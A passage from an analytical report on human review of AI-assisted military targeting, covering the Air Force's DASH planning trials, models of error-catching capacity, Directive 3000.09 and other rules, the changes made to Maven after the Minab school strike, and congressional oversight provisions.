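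Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the AI's advice, or giving advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also had to answer before they saw any advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. Answering first is not enough when people have no evidence to support their answer.

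In a 2026 study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, people reviewed court cases more accurately with an AI aid that provided citations. They were also significantly faster on most of the legal requirements they checked, with time savings of 24% to 34%. A tool that takes targeting reviewers straight to the latest image of a building might help them in the same way.

### The Air Force's trials of machine-made plans

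In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software helped crews plan operations. The Air Force said that in the first trial, in April, the software made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

The second trial, in July, involved choosing weapons for targets already identified. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, 400 times the rate. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so a reviewer needs more expertise to catch them.

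The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the software was about as accurate as people. Both descriptions could be true if the people's plans also had flaws. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

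In the third trial, in September, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned more complicated operations. Henley reported the results for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

That comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the crews and given them unfamiliar problems, and one participant had only two years' training. The makers of the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data for it beforehand. Generating plans was only one of 13 steps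 towards an order that a unit could carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operations. Software would probably still have an advantage in real operations because, unlike people, it does not forget figures under pressure, and the tools have presumably improved since the experiment.

In the second trial, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander needs only one good plan per problem, so nobody has to check them all. At one minute each, that would take a person more than 100 hours per company. If 70% of the plans are valid, a competent reviewer who picks them at random will need to check 1.4 on average to find a good one.

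But a force may strike every target on a list, so each wrong one matters. The second trial also assumed the target had been identified correctly. A plan to bomb a clinic listed as a warehouse would have counted as valid if the aircraft had enough fuel and the right weapon. The Air Force does not seem to have published how many of the software's flawed plans the crews caught, which would be the most useful figure for judging human oversight.

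### The arithmetic of checking

The number of wrong targets that get through a review is roughly:

Errors left = N × e × (1 − c × d)

Here *N* is the number of targets, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the share that reviewers check, and *d* the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. The values below are illustrative, because no armed force has published its own.

Suppose a staff has 1,000 targets, of which 1%, or ten, are wrong. Twenty reviewers each work ten hours and spend 30 minutes on a target, so they check 400 (*c* = 0.4). If a check finds an error 70% of the time (*d* = 0.7), they catch 10 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8 errors on average and miss 7.2. If the list grows to 2,000 targets, it contains 20 errors, but the same staff still check 400 targets and catch 2.8 errors, so they miss 17.2.

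*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that an institution responds only to the errors it observes. In this example, the log shows the same number of caught errors at 2,000 targets as at 1,000, so a commander who relies on it won't see that the number of missed errors has more than doubled.

| Illustrative case | Errors left, 1,000 targets | Errors left, 2,000 targets |
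|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, targets chosen at random | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| Each check takes 21 minutes instead of 30 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| 40 reviewers | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| 20 reviewers, riskiest 400 targets first | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| 20 reviewers and a machine check of every target | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| 20 reviewers who read only the same stale record | 9.8 | 19.8 |

The 21-minute case assumes that an aid saves reviewers 30% of their time, about as much as in the study of court cases. The time saved helps less than one might expect, because most targets still go unchecked.

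Adding reviewers helps until there are enough to check every target, which takes 50 reviewers for 1,000 targets. They would still miss three of the ten errors on average, and would catch all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). Checking every target a second time with a different source would leave about one error, but would take 100 reviewers in total.

Checking the riskiest targets first costs much less than adding staff. The table assumes that the 400 riskiest targets contain eight of the ten errors on the shorter list and 12 of the 20 on the longer one. On the shorter list, checking them first helps as much as doubling the staff. Staff could judge risk by the age of the record or by whether the building is near homes and schools. But if these are poor signs of risk, reviewers would check the wrong targets, and errors in the supposedly safe group would go unchecked.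 Reserving some checks for randomly chosen targets would reveal this problem and let staff estimate *e*.

The machine check in the table compares every target with a recent image. It flags 60% of the wrong records and 5% of the sound ones. For 1,000 targets, this produces about 56 flags, six of them on wrong records. Reviewers examine the flagged targets first, which takes 28 hours, then spend the rest of their time on unflagged targets. If the machine check flagged 40% of the sound records instead, there would be about 400 flags, enough to use up all the reviewers' time, and only one in 67 would be on a wrong record.

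Some ordinary review is worth keeping even when the software is good. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food-assistance payments. When the software detected only 60% of the errors it could in principle recognise, reviewing its flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review raised that to 25. With perfect detection, the figures were 21 and 27. Weak software combined with ordinary review therefore did better than perfect software alone, because there were some kinds of error the software could not recognise.

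Using several different programs can also help catch errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI models and commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A target folder that leaves out a clinic has the same kind of error. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how long people would need to check the combined output.

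Reviewers could instead make shorter checks on more targets. Spending 12 minutes on each of the 1,000 would catch more errors than spending 30 minutes on each of 400 if a 12-minute check found more than 28% of errors (0.4 × 0.7). That is plausible when the first few minutes are the most useful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with planted defects. It caught 32% of the defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. With 900 lookups for 900 defective drafts, one lookup each would catch 288 defects, while nine lookups on each of 100 drafts would catch only 100. But checks can be too short, as the 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described surely were.

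Better software can also reduce *e*, the share of targets that are wrong. If the list doubles to 2,000 but *e* falls to 0.5%, there are still ten errors. The original 20 reviewers would miss 8.6 of them, slightly more than the 7.2 they missed before. The gain would be smaller if reviewers trusted the better software more and checked its targets less carefully.

None of this helps much if reviewers only reread the outdated record that produced the target. The table uses an assumed *d* of 0.05 for this case, so doubling the staff would raise the number of errors caught per 1,000 targets only from 0.2 to 0.4. Longer checks would probably achieve even less.

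The commander can also limit strikes to targets the staff can check. Twenty reviewers can check 400 targets a day. If the force attacks only those, about 1.2 wrong ones get through that day, compared with 7.2 if it attacks all 1,000. Checking the whole list would take two and a half days, a short wait for fixed targets.

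## Rules and technical fixes meant to catch errors

No public American rule seems to limit a day's strikes to the number of targets staff can check. Lyngaas reported that when CNN asked the Pentagon in May 2026 what legal guidance applied to AI in war, an official cited Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. But that policy mainly covers how weapons behave after someone activates them. The mistake at Minab came earlier, when staff relied on a wrong description of a building.

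### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. FAS, a Washington research group, noted at the time that the directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", whether caused by human error, coding mistakes or cyberattacks. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

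Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". Some flexibility makes sense, because a crew facing a ballistic missile cannot take as long as a staff planning to bomb a warehouse. But without a minimum review time for each kind of target, a commander could defend both a 30-minute review and a 20-second one.

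Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test it again after changes. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases, and human-supervised defences such as Patriot are generally exempt. The 2023 rewrite of the rules added ethical principles, and a flowchart and working group to guide officials, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

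Maven largely falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon. Testers must examine software that suggests targets to an operator if it is built into an armed drone. But when Maven suggests the same target to a staff officer, who sends the coordinates to a missile crew, the directive covers only the missile. Even perfect testing of the Tomahawk would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

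CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring software like Maven under the directive. But a missile may stay the same for years, while developers can retrain a recognition model overnight. If senior officials had to approve every update, they would delay corrections as well as new features. A workable version might require their approval only for the first release and major new functions, and an automatic test on known cases for every other update. A July 2026 analysis in Just Security favours tightening the directive's definitions rather than overhauling it completely, partly because its categories may not suit new uses of AI.

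On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order's stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American troops and their allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials were already hurrying to meet the deadline. Yearly reviews could still be useful by giving the department a regular chance to extend the directive to software that only recommends targets.

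The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive seems to have become public since, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force.

### The 2026 AI strategy and other rules

The AI strategy that Hegseth released in January 2026 covers far more software than the directive, but it is mostly about adopting AI quickly. Military Times describes its aim as an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around what current AI can do. The strategy calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which gives testers little time. The emphasis on speed predates Hegseth, since the Pentagon's 2023 strategy listed fast kill chains as a goal.

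The department also began requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon has a fair argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight. But under this requirement, a company that knows its model is unreliable at identifying buildings could warn the Pentagon but not forbid it from using the model for that purpose. Lyngaas reported that the law makes commanders responsible for strikes but sets no explicit limits on AI's role in them, so it offers little extra protection.

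Britain's main policy is JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across the armed forces, including software that only gives advice. Teams must assess and document a system's risks throughout its life, and each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI. These duties cover the system as a whole and set no minimum check for each target. Britain also has no formal framework for reducing and responding to civilian harm, though an internal ministry report recommends one, according to ProPublica. Without a reliable way to find out whom a strike killed, the officer responsible for an AI system may never learn that the system made an error.

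Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to conduct a legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own policy. "Means or method" could be read to include targeting software, but a lawyer would probably approve a program that combines intelligence because it has many lawful uses. The review also takes place before anyone knows which records will be out of date on the day of a strike.

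At the United Nations, an expert group of more than 100 governments has for years discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets. It adopted a non-binding principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as quoted in Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*. The group was due to report to a treaty review conference in November 2026, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The General Assembly has opened wider talks on military AI that can also cover decision-support systems, but those talks are at an earlier stage.

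| Rule | Covers software that only recommends targets | Minimum check per target | Record | Deadline for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Largely not | None | Design and testing | None |
| 2026 AI strategy | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
| JSP 936 (Britain) | Yes | None | Risk assessments | None |
| Legal review of weapons | Unclear | None | Legal opinion, usually secret | None |
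| UN expert group's principle | Not directly | None | None | None |

The Pentagon has a stricter rule for computer code. Since 8 September 2026, its developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified, review it about as rigorously as human-written code, and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar rule for intelligence reports would have required someone to check the claim about the Chinese ship's cargo before the report went out. Code is easier to check, though, because developers can run it and see whether it fails.

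### What changed in Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

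The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it can contradict a military database. But Maven cannot correct the official databases. Suppose it flags a clinic that the records list as a warehouse, and staff drop the target. The building is still recorded as a warehouse, so planners who use the database without Maven could choose it again later, and the no-strike list may still omit it. A flag should therefore automatically send a change request to the organisation responsible for the record and keep the building off every target list until someone answers.

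Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch, The Decoder reported. The check would very likely have flagged the school in Minab, which had its own entry. It would be less reliable in places where few people add clinics or schools to maps, and an enemy could add a false listing to protect a depot.

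The designers would also have to choose how close a listing must be to trigger a flag. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets have a school, clinic or shop within 100 metres. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. If the software flagged only listings inside the outline of the target building, it might raise 40 flags, which would take under seven hours to review. But map markers are often off by a few metres, so the narrower search would miss some real cases. It would make sense to start with the narrow search and use the wide one only for schools and hospitals.

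### Expiry dates and logs

Doctrine already lets each joint force limit how old the intelligence behind a target may be. Software could enforce the limit by removing a target from the strike list when its intelligence gets too old, and keeping it off until an analyst has looked at a recent image. Commanders could not ignore a removal as easily as they reportedly ignored the alerts before Minab. A commander might still need to strike a removed air-defence site to protect pilots. The software could allow this if the commander gave a reason, which it would save with the commander's name.

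Expiry dates on target records create work, though probably less than it seems. A force with 10,000 records that all expired after a year would fall far behind if it redid each one at the pace of the North Korean update, about 3,000 targets a year. But checking whether a building has gained a playground does not require redoing the whole record. At ten minutes each, checking all 10,000 would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one analyst's working year.

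After a mistake, a log would help investigators reconstruct why software recommended a target. They need to know which version was running, what records and images it used, what it displayed, who opened the evidence and for how long, and who approved the strike. Ordinary records may not be enough, according to Just Security's article on investigations, because investigators can often see what went into a machine-learning system and what came out, but not how it got from one to the other. But digital logs may preserve much more about the minutes before a strike than people can remember.

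The log should save the software's output, because a language model may give a different answer when investigators ask the same question again. The log could also show that a reviewer approved a target four seconds after it appeared, without opening the image, though it could not show what the reviewer was thinking. A military command could look for such approvals every week instead of waiting for a strike to go wrong.

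Maven already tags its data, so a usable log might not need much new technology, only a rule requiring commands to keep the tags and investigators to consult them.

### Whether machine checks can be trusted

Software can check every target on a long list and check them all again an hour before the strike, which people cannot do at the tempo of the Iran war. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Such software could find changes that people miss, such as a wall or playground.

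The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports a defence official's claim that Maven is a "better layer of protection" for civilians, but the official seems to have meant the civilian protection centre's own tool. That tool may well add information missing from a target folder, but that does not show that Maven can replace the specialists who lost their jobs.

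A checker that relies on the same records as the planners will repeat the planners' mistakes. Suppose ten targets on a list are wrong, and for eight of them every source connected to Maven has the same outdated description. Software that finds every contradiction between sources would catch only the other two. Connecting another 50 sources would help only if some of them had newer information. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related argument, in discussing Minab, that AI can amplify and entrench existing intelligence failures even when it does not create them.

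People may also check less once they know that software is checking too. Some staff reportedly relied too much on Maven before Minab, and its new functions give them a better reason to rely on it. Whether the new functions make strikes safer depends on how many errors the software catches. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of wrong targets when working alone but only 20% when software also checks, and that the software and the reviewers miss errors independently. The software would then have to catch more than 37.5% of wrong targets for the two together to catch more than reviewers working alone.

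| Share of errors the software catches | Errors left if reviewers stay careful | Errors left if reviewers relax |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 50% | Not applicable |
| 30% | 35% | 56% |
| 60% | 20% | 32% |

A good checker is worth having even if reviewers become less careful, but a poor one can leave more errors than there were without it. False alarms would also take more of the reviewers' time.

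Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which kind Maven now has. The only public evidence of its performance comes from an unnamed person familiar with the work, who told Bloomberg, in a story printed in the Los Angeles Times, that the new functions had "already caught some anomalies". Those anomalies could have been several schools or a few misspelt place names. The person gave no rate of missed errors or false alarms.

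The Pentagon could test the software fairly at modest cost. It could collect 100 sites that changed from military to civilian use in the past decade, mix them with sites that did not, and give the software only the information available before anyone corrected the records. A hundred changed sites would be enough to estimate the share the software catches to within about ten percentage points. The test should exclude Minab, because the developers wrote the new functions with that error in mind.

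### Testimony in September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that investigates human rights but cannot pass bills, held a hearing on military AI in September. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person approving a strike may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. She wanted testers to check whether operators could interrupt the system under realistic time pressure. Such tests would fill a gap, because testing the software alone cannot show whether its users notice its mistakes.

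Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different results, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct a recommendation later. He also asked that targeting and intelligence staff receive special training.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law does not currently require. This would be useful, but the department can report AI's role only if somebody recorded it at the time. The information would also come late, as the figures for Yemen did, so it would help outsiders count errors but would not help staff fix them quickly.

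Feldstein asked how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, if at all. He suggested reviewing operations to see whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. Such reviews should include strikes that nobody has complained about, since relatives of the dead may not know whom to contact. But Feldstein pointed out that software works within limits that people set, including how many civilian deaths commanders will accept.

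The commission opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car, noticed panic on one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison noticed evidence that a rule about armed men would have missed, but he was close enough to make eye contact, which a staff officer approving targets from a list cannot do.

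### The defence bill

The public may learn more about Minab through the annual defence authorisation bill. In committee, House members added a requirement for the Pentagon to report on its investigation, according to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats. The provision, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to submit its final report to the committee within 30 days of completing it, The Straits Times reported. The full House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

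This provision's weakness is that the 30 days begin only when the Pentagon completes the report, and in October the Pentagon was still describing the investigation as ongoing. Representative García's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* proposed a stronger version that would start the 30 days when the bill became law and make the Pentagon publish some of the records, with redactions. The House probably did not adopt this version, since The Straits Times was still describing the Jacobs provision in October.

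The Senate committee's version puts more pressure on Hegseth personally by withholding 75% of his travel funds until the committee receives the investigations of Minab and three strikes in Yemen in 2025 (Federal Times, 2026). AP (2026) reported that senators wanted the investigations unredacted. The Pentagon could not satisfy this provision by leaving the report unfinished. Withholding money may also work better than a deadline alone, because the administration has refused to follow some requirements in the previous year's defence law (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*).

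The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, but Senate Democrats blocked it in July to protest the Iran war, and this also held up the provision on Minab. In August, a table by JINSA (2026), a Washington group focused on American and Israeli security, listed civilian-harm investigations as a subject of both chambers' bills. Negotiators could therefore keep the subject in a final bill, though the two versions differ a good deal.

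On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards passing the defence bill in a package with temporary government funding, as current funding runs out on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune said the defence bill had "come together" enough to pass. But the parties were still negotiating over limits on operations against Iran, and it was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept them. No final text seems to have been public by 5 December, so the Pentagon still had no new legal deadline for handing over the Minab report.
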